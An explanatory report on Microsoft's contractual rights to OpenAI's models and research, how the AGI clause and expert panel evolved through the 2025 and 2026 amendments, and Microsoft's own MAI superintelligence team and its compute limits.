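# Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and its own superintelligence effort

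## How Microsoft and OpenAI became dependent on each other

Microsoft has financed OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, since 2019. It owns about a quarter of OpenAI, has a licence to use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and builds those models into software it sells. Its Microsoft AI division also trains its own large models, under the name MAI. If OpenAI stopped advancing its models, Microsoft's ability to carry on would depend on what the contracts allow, how good its own models are, and who has the computers and the people. Whether Microsoft would choose to carry on is a separate question that requires different evidence.

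Carrying on could mean that Microsoft keeps running the models OpenAI has already finished, or that it builds the better models OpenAI would have built next. Only building better models continues the frontier, which here means both the most capable AI models at a given time and the work of surpassing them. It is also much harder than running existing ones because of how developers make models.

### Making a model and running it

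Suppose a programmer asks an AI assistant to fix a short function that averages a list of numbers. The function crashes when the list is empty because it divides by zero.

The assistant began as a network of billions of adjustable numbers, set more or less at random. In the first and usually largest stage of training, called pre-training, the developer runs a huge amount of text, including a great deal of public code, through this network. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The text probably includes a function much like the programmer's, which divides a total by the length of the list. Suppose the network gives the correct next token a probability of 0.1. Its error is then the negative natural logarithm of 0.1, or about 2.3. If it had given that token a probability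 of 0.6, the error would have been about 0.5. The training program shifts all the numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats this with the next batch of text, through trillions of tokens. Developers track progress by the model's average error on a fixed text, called its log-perplexity, which is lower for better models.

Pre-training produces the base model. It has learned a lot about programming, since predicting code well requires some grasp of what the code does. But it continues text and does not yet reliably answer requests. If the programmer types "my function crashes on an empty list", a base model may well add a second complaint or a string of forum replies, because that is what tends to follow such a sentence on the web.

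Post-training covers everything the developer does to the model after that. Typically, the developer first trains it on example requests with good answers, so that it learns to respond to the programmer. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. For the averaging function, the model might write fifty different repairs while a separate program runs each one against a set of tests, including one that uses an empty list. Training then makes the repairs that passed more likely. Developers use the same method to teach models to reason at length before answering.

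When training stops, the adjustable numbers, called the model's weights, stay fixed. They are stored as files that anyone with access can copy. To serve the model, an operator loads the weights onto chips in a data centre and feeds in the programmer's request, and the model produces its answer token by token. Serving doesn't change the weights, so the programmer's later requests go to the same model.

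A company that has a model's weights, the code to run them and enough chips can serve the model for years without the developer's help. It can also post-train the model further. But it cannot learn from the weights how the developer chose and cleaned the training data, which tests the developer used in reinforcement learning, or which expensive experiments failed. To train a better model from scratch, the company would need that knowledge or people able to rediscover it.

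For several years, Microsoft owned the computers and OpenAI had most of the knowledge of how to train a frontier model on them. OpenAI (2023) said it trained all of its models on supercomputers in Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing service. Microsoft (2023) said the same models ran in Azure to power products such as GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers like the one in the example.

### Computing power in exchange for technology

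OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Its charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The founders soon wanted more computing power than a nonprofit could easily pay for. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said this became clear in August 2017, when an OpenAI system beat an elite human player in a video game competition, according to a court report by Piedmont Exedra (2026).

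In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, which OpenAI wrote at the time was designed to put the mission ahead of returns. Investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in.

Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. OpenAI (2019) explained that building a product was the obvious way to cover its computing costs but would have changed its focus, so it preferred to license some of its technology to Microsoft. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and also called itself OpenAI's preferred partner for bringing new AI technologies to market (Microsoft, 2019). In 2020, Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI had released that year. According to Quartz (2026), Microsoft invested another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023.

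Press reports usually put Microsoft's total investment in OpenAI at more than $13 billion, which is the amount promised. By the end of June 2026, Microsoft had committed $13.0 billion and paid $11.9 billion of it, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with US securities regulators.

Much of what outsiders know about the deal comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in May 2026 that Microsoft supplied capital, custom-built supercomputers and cloud services, Piedmont Exedra reported. In return, he said, Microsoft received OpenAI's know-how and an exclusive licence to use and sell its technology, though OpenAI could still sell it too. Microsoft also earned income from cloud fees, a share of profits and its equity in OpenAI. He said it also gained a say in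 major decisions that affected OpenAI's commercial side, and the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI.

Microsoft could not afford to build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so it gave OpenAI scarce computing power that its own AI teams would otherwise have had. Nadella called this a "one-way door" and said that Microsoft was outsourcing much of its core development and "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", as GeekWire reported from the trial. In an email of April 2022, while Microsoft was preparing the $10 billion investment, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had launched its personal computer in 1981 with an operating system from Microsoft, then a small supplier, and Microsoft ended up with most of the power in that industry. Nadella's testimony served Microsoft's defense in court, but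 he wrote the email before the lawsuit, and Musk's lawyer presented it to the jury.

From January 2023, each company's business depended on the other. Microsoft committed to putting OpenAI's models into its consumer and business products, and it sold access to them through the Azure OpenAI Service. OpenAI ran all its research, its products and its service for outside developers on Azure. When OpenAI's board briefly dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, that November, Microsoft offered jobs to all of OpenAI's staff.

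By 2025 each company was looking for alternatives to the other. OpenAI arranged computing power from Oracle, while Microsoft began offering models from Anthropic and from Musk's company xAI. Their financial tie still kept growing. Microsoft booked $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including OpenAI's payments under their revenue-sharing deal. In the following quarter it booked $10 billion, about 11 percent of its total revenue. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) notes that this was more than Microsoft made from any one of Xbox, search and advertising, or Windows PC licensing and Surface devices.

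### The AGI clause

In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license only "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI later explained on its website that its board would determine when it had attained AGI, and that such a system would fall outside Microsoft's licences and the other commercial terms between them (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Nadella likewise agreed in his testimony that the early contracts gave Microsoft no interest in OpenAI's technology after AGI.

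Accounts differ on how much Microsoft stood to lose. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a clause that would have voided Microsoft's commercial rights. *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025) describes a narrower clause that let Microsoft keep the models it already had but risked cutting it off from every later one. OpenAI's published wording fits the narrower reading better, because it excluded the AGI system but kept the licence to earlier technology. Even so, the loss would have been severe. Microsoft could have been left with a model that can fix a single function while OpenAI sold one that writes and maintains the whole program.

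The clause gave OpenAI leverage because OpenAI decided when it applied, and the definition of AGI was vague. "Most economically valuable work" is hard to measure, and the 2019 announcement's description, a system that masters more fields than any one human, is no easier to test. *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI early on the basis of some high-performing model. The clause benefited OpenAI even without a declaration, because Microsoft was building OpenAI's models into its main products and had to allow in any negotiation for the chance of losing access to new ones. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI itself, so it could not simply prepare a replacement.

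The Information reported in December 2024, in a passage that Willison reproduces, that an undisclosed agreement between the companies the previous year had defined AGI financially. OpenAI would reach AGI only once it had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. How this test fitted with the board's power to decide when AGI had been reached is not public. It would presumably have made a very early declaration harder to defend. But it protected Microsoft's investment better than its products, because once OpenAI had systems that could pay the investors in full, Microsoft could collect its money and still lose access to whatever OpenAI developed next. The financial columnist Matt Levine had imagined a similar outcome in 2023, with OpenAI paying its investors their capped return and then parting ways with them.

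The clause also had a justification, because a nonprofit that exists to make AGI benefit everyone has a reason not to sign AGI over to one company in advance. OpenAI capped investors' returns for similar reasons. Both limits became harder to keep as OpenAI needed more capital.

### The 2025 recapitalisation

In December 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced that its board was reconsidering the company's structure. The capped-profit subsidiary made it difficult to raise as much money as OpenAI now wanted. The Japanese investor SoftBank had agreed to put in $40 billion, but half of that depended on OpenAI restructuring and lifting the cap, according to *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The attorneys general of California and Delaware resisted an earlier plan to remove the nonprofit altogether, and OpenAI settled on a version that left the nonprofit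 in charge.

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI's for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This kind of company can pay unlimited returns to shareholders but must also advance a stated mission and consider the interests of others its business affects. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

OpenAI could not make this change without Microsoft. Microsoft held a claim on the old subsidiary's profits, and the plan would turn such claims into ordinary shares. Nolan reported that talks between the two companies lasted nearly a year and were the main obstacle to the restructuring. The AGI clause had given OpenAI leverage by letting it threaten Microsoft's access to future models. The talks shifted the leverage to Microsoft, which could now hold up billions of dollars that OpenAI needed. Microsoft used it to obtain, among other things, a licence that runs through 2032 and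 includes models made after AGI.

According to the joint announcement published by OpenAI (2025), Microsoft held a stake of roughly 27 percent, worth about $135 billion. This is the percentage if all convertible instruments were converted into shares. Without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, it would have been 32.5 percent. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the Foundation's stake at closing as 26 percent, with the remaining 47 percent held by employees, former employees and other investors. Microsoft (2026) reported that its own stake was about 27 percent at the end of March 2026 and about 25 percent three months later.

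A stake of that size means Microsoft gains a great deal if OpenAI prospers, but it does not put Microsoft in charge. The Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time, and its safety and security committee can halt the release of new models. Microsoft accounts for its stake using the equity method, which is for investments that bring influence without control. If OpenAI's leaders or the Foundation decided to pause, Microsoft could object as a shareholder, but its shares alone would not let it overrule them. To carry on without them, it would have to rely on its licence and its own laboratory.

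## Which OpenAI technology Microsoft may use, and until when

Microsoft's licence for OpenAI's models and products lasts through 2032, but under the October 2025 agreement, its rights to the research methods behind them last through 2030 at most. The companies amended that agreement in April 2026 without saying whether the 2030 limit still applies.

Most of what outsiders know about the current terms comes from two short announcements that the companies issued jointly on 28 October 2025 and 27 April 2026, neither of which included the contract. Microsoft listed the first announcement as an exhibit to its October 2025 filing with US securities regulators, but not the agreement itself. OpenAI would normally have to describe its most important contracts before selling shares to the public. But *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed its first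 paperwork for a listing confidentially in June 2026.

The trial of Musk's lawsuit made one complete contract public, the 36-page agreement from 2019. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defines AGI in nearly the same words as OpenAI's charter. The companies have since rewritten their terms, so the 2019 agreement can't be used to establish what Microsoft may use today.

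The dates are easy to confuse, even for people close to the deal. Days after the October announcement, Altman and Nadella appeared together on investor Brad Gerstner's podcast BG2, in the episode *All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella*. Gerstner said that Azure would be the only big cloud service allowed to sell OpenAI's leading models until 2032, unless AGI came sooner. Altman replied that this exclusivity ran through 2030. In the written announcement, OpenAI and Microsoft had said only that it would last until AGI, without giving a year. The table below follows the companies' written terms.

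| Type of IP | What it covers | How long Microsoft's rights last | What could end them sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and product IP | OpenAI's models and products, including models it makes after AGI | Through 2032 | Nothing the companies have announced, though models after AGI come with undefined "safety guardrails" |
| Weights, architecture, inference code and fine-tuning code | What an operator needs to run a finished model and train it further | No separate date; presumably through 2032, since the models are useless without them | Nothing announced, except perhaps for models OpenAI keeps internal |
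| Data-centre IP | Hardware and software for data centres, including OpenAI's chip programme, according to Nadella | No date announced | Nothing announced |
| Research IP | Confidential methods for developing models, and models meant only for internal use or research | Through 2030, under the October 2025 terms | The expert panel verifying AGI, under the same terms |
| Consumer hardware | Devices OpenAI develops for consumers | No rights since October 2025 | Does not apply |

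### Finished models and research methods

The licence for models and products is the most secure of Microsoft's rights because it no longer ends with AGI. The companies did not explain its one condition, that models made after AGI come "with appropriate safety guardrails". This might only require Microsoft to test a model and filter its answers before selling it, or it might let OpenAI withhold a model until OpenAI is satisfied with Microsoft's precautions. The difference would matter a great deal if OpenAI paused because it thought its newest model was dangerous.

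In October, Microsoft and OpenAI listed several things that do not count as research IP, so Microsoft keeps its rights to them. The list includes a model's weights and its architecture, which is the design of the network, such as how many layers it has and how they connect. It also includes inference code, which runs a finished model, and fine-tuning code, which trains a finished model further, usually on a smaller set of examples. Microsoft can therefore load the weights onto its own chips and change them, as well as send requests to a model on OpenAI's servers.

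On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, Nadella gave the example of an AI agent that Microsoft had built for Excel. Microsoft adapts a model from OpenAI's GPT family to work with the spreadsheet's formulas, whereas an ordinary assistant might process only an image of the spreadsheet. The agent can therefore find and fix its own formula errors. Nadella said Microsoft would use reinforcement learning and some mid-training for this kind of work. In mid-training, a developer continues to train a model on selected data, usually between pre-training and post-training. On BG2, he said Microsoft pays no royalties for its access to OpenAI's models, and compared it to having a frontier model for free.

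Microsoft would need OpenAI's research IP to repeat and extend OpenAI's work. The companies defined research IP as the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models and systems. This presumably includes much that is not evident from the model weights, such as how OpenAI produced thousands of programming tasks with reliable tests for reinforcement learning.

The boundary between research IP and other IP is hard to draw, because code is often the most exact record of a method. Microsoft keeps its rights to fine-tuning code, but the companies did not say whether this includes the software OpenAI uses for large-scale reinforcement learning. If it does, Microsoft has long-term rights to a good part of what makes a modern model capable. The companies did not mention pre-training code or training data. Pre-training code fits the definition of research IP fairly well, but training data does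 not clearly belong in either category. Lockwood, who summarises the agreement on a personal website, also finds the distinction unclear.

Microsoft's rights clearly cover the architecture of OpenAI's models, which gives it some knowledge it could use to build new ones. An engineer who knows how OpenAI laid out a successful network can copy that layout. But the engineer would still have to train the new network starting from random numbers, and the layout gives little help with choosing the data or the reinforcement learning tasks.

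The October agreement also gave these rights different end dates. In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) described a single contract that ran through 2030 and let it use OpenAI's IP, "inclusive of model and infrastructure", in products such as its Copilot assistant. The October agreement added two years for models and products but none for research methods. Under those terms, Microsoft could still run and adapt OpenAI's models from 2031 but would have no right to learn how OpenAI makes them.

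### What Nadella claimed about the scope of the rights

Some of Nadella's remarks sound broader than the written terms. In the November interview, he said that Microsoft had access to OpenAI's programme to design its own AI chips. When Dylan Patel, one of the two interviewers, asked how much access, Nadella replied, "All of it." Patel then asked whether consumer hardware was the only IP Microsoft did not have, and Nadella said, "That's it."

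Patel and Nadella were discussing chips and data centres, where the written terms do give Microsoft broad rights. The exchange is good evidence that data-centre IP includes OpenAI's chip designs. It is little evidence of what rights Microsoft has to training methods, although out of context it could be read as a claim to everything OpenAI knows except its consumer devices. The companies had set a separate time limit on research IP only weeks earlier.

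The other interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, went further, telling Nadella that Microsoft theoretically had the right to "fork OpenAI's monorepo", meaning to copy OpenAI's code repository and develop the copy independently. He also said that Microsoft could distil OpenAI's models, meaning to train its own models on their outputs. A copy of the repository would be extremely valuable to Microsoft after a pause, since it would probably contain the software OpenAI uses to train and run its models.

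Nadella neither confirmed nor denied this. He said Microsoft would use OpenAI's models as much as possible across its products, and that he did not want to spend computing power duplicating them. The published terms support part of the interviewer's claim, because they give Microsoft the inference and fine-tuning code. Whether they cover the rest of the repository depends on how much of it counts as research IP.

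### A strong model that OpenAI keeps to itself

OpenAI might train a very capable model and never sell it. It could use the model to speed up its own research, or judge it too dangerous to release. If OpenAI paused releases while its researchers kept working, its best model would be an unreleased one. Microsoft's right to use such a model depends on two sentences in the October announcement that are hard to reconcile.

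The companies gave "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as an example of research IP. In the next sentence they wrote that, "beyond that", research IP does not include model weights, model architecture or the other items that Microsoft keeps. Because a model consists mainly of its weights and architecture, the two sentences seem to conflict over whether most of an internal model is research IP.

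The conflict disappears if "beyond that" means "apart from internal models". All of an internal model, including its weights, would then count as research IP, and the exceptions would apply only to other models. Microsoft could use the internal model until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. After that, it would have no right to the model unless OpenAI released it, in which case Microsoft could presumably use it through 2032.

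The list of exceptions can also be read literally, in which case no model's weights are research IP. Microsoft could then use an internal model's weights for as long as any other model's, presumably through 2032, and only its access to the methods behind the model would end earlier.

Suppose that OpenAI finishes such a model at the start of 2029 and uses it only for its own research. If the whole model counts as research IP, Microsoft may use it through 2030, but loses that right around the middle of 2029 if OpenAI declares then that the model is AGI and the panel quickly agrees. If the weights do not count as research IP, Microsoft may use them through 2032. The same AGI declaration would not shorten that period, but Microsoft's use would then be subject to the safety guardrails.

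Treating the whole internal model as research IP seems to fit the wording better. If its weights, architecture and code all fell outside research IP, the companies would have had little reason to name internal models as an example of it. But they listed weights without limiting them to released models, and Microsoft could point to that. A judge would interpret the contract, which may well define these terms more carefully than the blog post does.

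On either interpretation, the October terms gave Microsoft some right, for the time being, to models that OpenAI kept internal. It is unclear how long that right lasts, and it could end when Microsoft would most want to use it. A model strong enough to make OpenAI pause might also be strong enough for OpenAI to declare it AGI. If the whole model counted as research IP, a verified declaration would end Microsoft's access to it, even though Microsoft's licence includes models made after AGI.

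The word "intended" is also hard to apply, because only OpenAI knows what it intends. Developers commonly use a new model internally for weeks or months before releasing it, and sometimes drop a planned release. OpenAI could therefore affect Microsoft's rights by changing its plans for a model. The contract may include a test that prevents OpenAI from calling a commercial model internal to keep it from Microsoft, but the companies have not announced one.

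### The expert panel

Before October 2025, OpenAI's board decided when OpenAI had reached AGI. Under the new agreement, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. The companies described no way for Microsoft to start this process or for the panel to act before OpenAI made a declaration.

Microsoft's rights to research IP were to last until the panel verified AGI or 2030 ended, whichever came first. Its exclusive rights and OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to it were to last until the panel verified AGI. The exclusive rights included Azure's position as the only cloud service selling direct access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft's licence for models and products ran through 2032 regardless of the panel's decision, but after a verified declaration other companies could have obtained the models too.

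These consequences gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. The panel kept OpenAI from deciding alone whether AGI had been reached. Microsoft had less to lose than under the old clause because it would keep the models its products relied on.

The companies did not announce who would sit on the panel, how they would choose its members, or how long it could take, so it is hard to judge how well the panel could have done its job. On BG2, Gerstner described a jury that the two companies would basically select and that would have to decide relatively quickly. Altman and Nadella both called the process good, but neither confirmed those details.

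The companies also did not publish the standard the panel would apply. The 2019 contract used the charter's definition, while the later agreement that The Information reported set a financial test. In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed, but they did not include the definition. The panel could easily have reached different answers about the same model under the two tests, because the first required comparing AI with human workers across most of the economy and the second required estimating how much profit OpenAI's systems could generate.

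### What changed in April 2026

The February statement also confirmed that Microsoft still had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products. By then the exclusivity was getting in the way of OpenAI's other deals. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that OpenAI arranged in summer 2025 to run its services partly on Google's cloud. In February 2026 OpenAI made Amazon the only outside cloud company to distribute its new platform for managing teams of AI agents, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but did not go to court.

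Two months later, in April, Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that Microsoft would keep a non-exclusive licence for OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and that OpenAI could offer all its products through any cloud service. According to Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026), this freed OpenAI to expand its work with Amazon, and to sell its models through Google if the two companies could agree on terms.

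Microsoft can do as much with OpenAI's models under a non-exclusive licence as it could before, but competitors could now obtain the same rights. If OpenAI paused, Microsoft might therefore not be the only company able to build on OpenAI's models. The deals that Directions on Microsoft describes involve computing power, investment and distribution, and do not by themselves entitle Amazon or Google to train OpenAI's models further for their own purposes. But Microsoft's licence no longer prevents OpenAI from granting that right.

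After the April announcement, Microsoft no longer had exclusive rights that a finding of AGI by the expert panel could end. The companies wrote that OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers from this phrase that the AGI clause is no longer in effect, and notes that The Verge came to the same conclusion. The inference is hard to dispute for the payments. It also seems sound for the model licence, which already survived AGI under the October terms and which the companies again said runs through 2032.

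The companies' April announcement, which Microsoft also published on its own blog, mentioned neither research IP nor the panel. Microsoft's rights to research methods may therefore continue as before, with the panel still able to end them early. They may instead run through 2030 whatever happens with AGI, or Microsoft may have given them up.

Microsoft most likely still has its rights to OpenAI's research. The companies called the new agreement an amendment, and an amendment normally leaves in place whatever it does not change. Giving up the research more than four years early would also have been a large concession by Microsoft, and the companies would probably have mentioned it. It is less certain that the panel still exists. The companies said they wanted to make their partnership simpler and more predictable, and they would have had little reason to keep a panel whose only remaining task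 was to cut off one of Microsoft's rights. However, the announcement has only five points, and the companies did not say that these were the only changes.

The answer also affects Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's unreleased models. If Microsoft gave up its rights to research IP in April, and an entire internal model counts as research IP, then Microsoft now has no right to any model that OpenAI intends to keep internal. If the October terms on research IP still apply, Microsoft has a right to those models, probably for about four more years.

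### What Microsoft cannot get from a licence

Microsoft has a licence to use what OpenAI has made, but the companies have published no term that obliges OpenAI to make anything more. If OpenAI stopped training new models now, Microsoft would have six years of rights to models that would improve only if Microsoft improved them.

The April agreement requires OpenAI to bring its products to Azure first, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what a product needs. This requirement has no effect if OpenAI releases no new product. Altman, appearing beside a business partner on BG2, said that even if OpenAI had superintelligence tomorrow, it would still want Microsoft's help getting it to people. This was a friendly statement of intent and did not commit OpenAI to release anything.

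There is also no published rule about when and how OpenAI must hand over a model. This hardly matters for models that Microsoft already runs in Azure, because the weights are in Microsoft's data centres. But if OpenAI trained a model on another company's computers, Microsoft might have the right to use it and still have to wait for OpenAI to send the files. If OpenAI refused, Microsoft could sue, but the case might well last longer than the model stayed at the frontier.

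The companies have not said which versions of a model OpenAI must share with Microsoft, or whether an unfinished model counts as a model under the licence. Developers save many intermediate versions, called checkpoints, during training. A company continuing OpenAI's work would ideally have the base model, which it could post-train in its own way, as well as the finished assistant. If OpenAI stopped a large training run halfway, the unfinished weights could be very valuable to someone with the computers to complete the run. Nadella's plan to do mid-training on OpenAI's models suggests that Microsoft receives more than the final version of at least some of them, since mid-training usually comes before post-training.

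Files and legal rights would not give Microsoft everything OpenAI's researchers know, because much of what they have learned about a difficult training run may exist only in their heads and in scattered notes and messages. The early contracts let Microsoft place employees inside OpenAI, and those employees might have picked up some of this directly. The companies have not said whether that right survived the later agreements. Nor have they said whether OpenAI must explain its methods to Microsoft's engineers or need only let them read its documents and code. With only the documents and code, Microsoft would depend on how well OpenAI had recorded its methods.

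The published terms are equally vague about what happens when Microsoft's rights end. By 2031, its researchers could have spent years working with OpenAI's methods. Microsoft may be free to keep using what they learned, or it may have to stop and show that its later models do not rely on it. A similar problem arises with the models after 2032. When Microsoft trains an OpenAI model to work in Excel, the result is still largely OpenAI's model with adjusted weights. Unless the contract lets Microsoft keep such adapted models, it would have to replace them in its products by 2033.

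## How Microsoft became free to build its own frontier models

Until October 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred it from trying to build AGI and limited how large a model it could train. A new agreement that month allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI and kept a limit only on models it builds towards AGI with OpenAI's intellectual property. Microsoft therefore now has a reason to develop its best models without it.

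### The old restrictions

Most of what is publicly known about the old restrictions comes from interviews that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, gave in November 2025. Suleyman co-founded the AI lab DeepMind, now owned by Google, and later the start-up Inflection. He and several Inflection researchers joined Microsoft in March 2024, where he ran the company's new consumer AI division.

Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that Microsoft could not do its own AGI research or train a model that needed more than a certain amount of computation. Suleyman told them this was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) and Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) also report the bar on pursuing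 AGI. Microsoft and OpenAI in effect confirmed the bar in October, when they announced that Microsoft "can now" pursue AGI independently. They have never published the size of the computation cap.

The contract set the cap in FLOP, the arithmetic operations a computer performs. Goldman and Kahn explain the unit as operations per second, which measures a computer's speed, but a limit on the size of a model would more sensibly count all the operations in its training. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per adjustable number in the network per token of text. Training a network with 100 billion adjustable numbers on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the cap had been set there, Microsoft could have doubled the network's size only by halving the text.

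The cap probably also made the ban on pursuing AGI easier to enforce. It could take years to settle whether a research project counted as pursuing AGI, but an engineer can estimate the FLOP in a training run from the number of chips and how long they ran.

It is less clear how long the bar would have lasted. Suleyman discussed it with Business Insider, but later articles about the interview disagree on who gave the end date. Windows Central's *OpenAI may have just handed Microsoft the keys to the AI kingdom* attributes a bar through 2030 to an unnamed person who knew the contract, while TelecomLive's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman* attributes the date to Suleyman. The date is plausible either way, because the companies' main contract also ran through 2030.

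Under these restrictions Microsoft built smaller language models and models for images and voice, and post-trained OpenAI's models for particular uses. Early in 2025 Suleyman described this as a strategy. Windows Central quotes him as saying that Microsoft would play "a very tight second", with models three to six months behind OpenAI's. The later interviews suggest that the contract had left him little choice. A fixed cap would also have made second place hard to keep, since the leading developers use more computation every year.

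### The release and its condition

In October 2025 the companies agreed that Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with third parties. But until OpenAI declares AGI, any model Microsoft builds towards AGI with OpenAI's IP is subject to compute thresholds. The companies gave no numbers, and described the thresholds only as "significantly larger" than the systems developers were then using to train the leading models.

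Microsoft could build a very large model by further training OpenAI's best model, which its licence covers, on more text and harder tasks. That would save it the cost of starting again, but the thresholds would apply if the aim was AGI. It could also start from random weights and use only its own code and data. The published terms set no limit on a model made this way.

Many projects would fall in between. Microsoft's researchers might copy a detail of OpenAI's architecture, or have an OpenAI model write practice problems for a new Microsoft model. The companies have not said whether this would count as using OpenAI's IP. If it did, one shortcut early in a project could put a limit on the finished model, and perhaps on every later model that Microsoft developed from it. Removing the shortcut afterwards could mean repeating the whole training run, which would cost much more than keeping OpenAI's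 technology out from the start.

Microsoft seems to have done this with its first reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1. In a June 2026 speech, reproduced in Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), Suleyman said the model had climbed "entirely from the bottom" with "zero distillation". He gave a commercial reason, that customers can trust a model whose training data is clean and properly licensed. He did not mention the thresholds, but the records that would reassure a customer would also help Microsoft show OpenAI that the model contains none of OpenAI's IP. A model without that IP does not depend on the licence that expires in 2032.

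The thresholds may have been generous in October 2025 but could still become a constraint. In the same speech, Suleyman predicted that the computation used to train frontier models would grow another thousandfold in the next few years. As an illustration, if this growth took four years from October 2025 at a steady rate, computation would increase tenfold every sixteen months. The leading developers would then pass a threshold of ten times the computation of the leading models in October 2025 in early 2027, and a threshold of a hundred times that amount in the middle of 2028.

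A pause at OpenAI would make this more urgent. If OpenAI stopped work without declaring AGI, Microsoft could develop OpenAI's last model towards AGI only up to the thresholds, and it has no published way to trigger a declaration itself. The companies also have not said whether the computation OpenAI already used on a model counts towards the thresholds. If it does, Microsoft might be able to do little further training of OpenAI's largest models.

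Microsoft and OpenAI did not mention the thresholds when they amended their agreement in April 2026, so the thresholds probably still apply, as do the rights to research IP. But the thresholds last only until AGI is declared. If Willison is right that the AGI clause is dead, and the companies have also dropped the process for declaring AGI, the thresholds have either lapsed or will apply for the rest of the contract. Microsoft can avoid the question by building models without OpenAI's IP.

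### The superintelligence team

Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team on 6 November 2025, nine days after the new agreement. Karén Simonyan, who had come with him from Inflection, became its chief scientist. Goldman and Kahn report that the team included researchers Microsoft had already hired from Google, DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. The researchers from OpenAI may be both a help and a risk to a laboratory that wants to avoid OpenAI's IP, since they could know methods that OpenAI considers confidential.

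Suleyman also ran the consumer version of Copilot until March 2026. That month, in *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, Nadella and Suleyman told employees that Jacob Andreou would take charge of Copilot for both consumers and businesses, which would free Suleyman to concentrate on models. Suleyman wrote that he would deliver world-class models for Microsoft over the next five years. Law (2026), in *Microsoft Overhauls Copilot Leadership to Drive Enterprise Adoption*, attributes the change mainly to Copilot's weak sales. Three years after the commercial launch, only about 3 percent of Microsoft 365's business subscribers were paying for the assistant.

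A week later, Microsoft hired a group of researchers from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit that Microsoft's late co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. GeekWire reported that the hires included Ali Farhadi, who had just left as Ai2's chief executive, and Sophie Lebrecht, its former chief operating officer. Microsoft also hired Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led Ai2's OLMo language models, and Ranjay Krishna, who led its Molmo models for images and text. At least six more followed, and GeekWire reported that the ten included the core of the OLMo project. A Microsoft spokesperson said they were working on the superintelligence team's core mission and on post-training.

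Funding explains much of their move. The chair of Ai2's board said Farhadi wanted to do research at the extreme frontier, where companies spend billions of dollars, and that this was very hard inside a nonprofit. Ai2's main funder had also come to prefer practical uses of AI over building new foundation models.

These recruits suit Microsoft's purpose well. Ai2 publishes the weights, training data, code and evaluation tools behind its models, so the OLMo researchers have built complete language models in public, using methods that do not require access to OpenAI's confidential work. However, they could not gain experience with the largest training runs at Ai2.

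The team is fairly small. In spring 2026 Nadella and Suleyman addressed about 350 employees at its off-site meeting in Miami, according to The Times of India's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman*. Microsoft has not published the team's budget. Suleyman declined to tell Fortune how many chips it had, though he announced in November 2025 that a cluster of GB200s, then among Nvidia's most advanced chips, was running. Windows Central has reported his warning that frontier AI could require hundreds of billions of dollars.

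By August 2026 Farhadi headed the superintelligence team, while Suleyman remained chief executive of Microsoft AI. Farhadi told GeekWire that the priority was to build high-quality models, both for general use and for particular fields. He expected AI companies to compete more on cost, reliability, specialisation and deployment than on building larger models with higher benchmark scores. When asked about AGI, he said he didn't understand what that meant.

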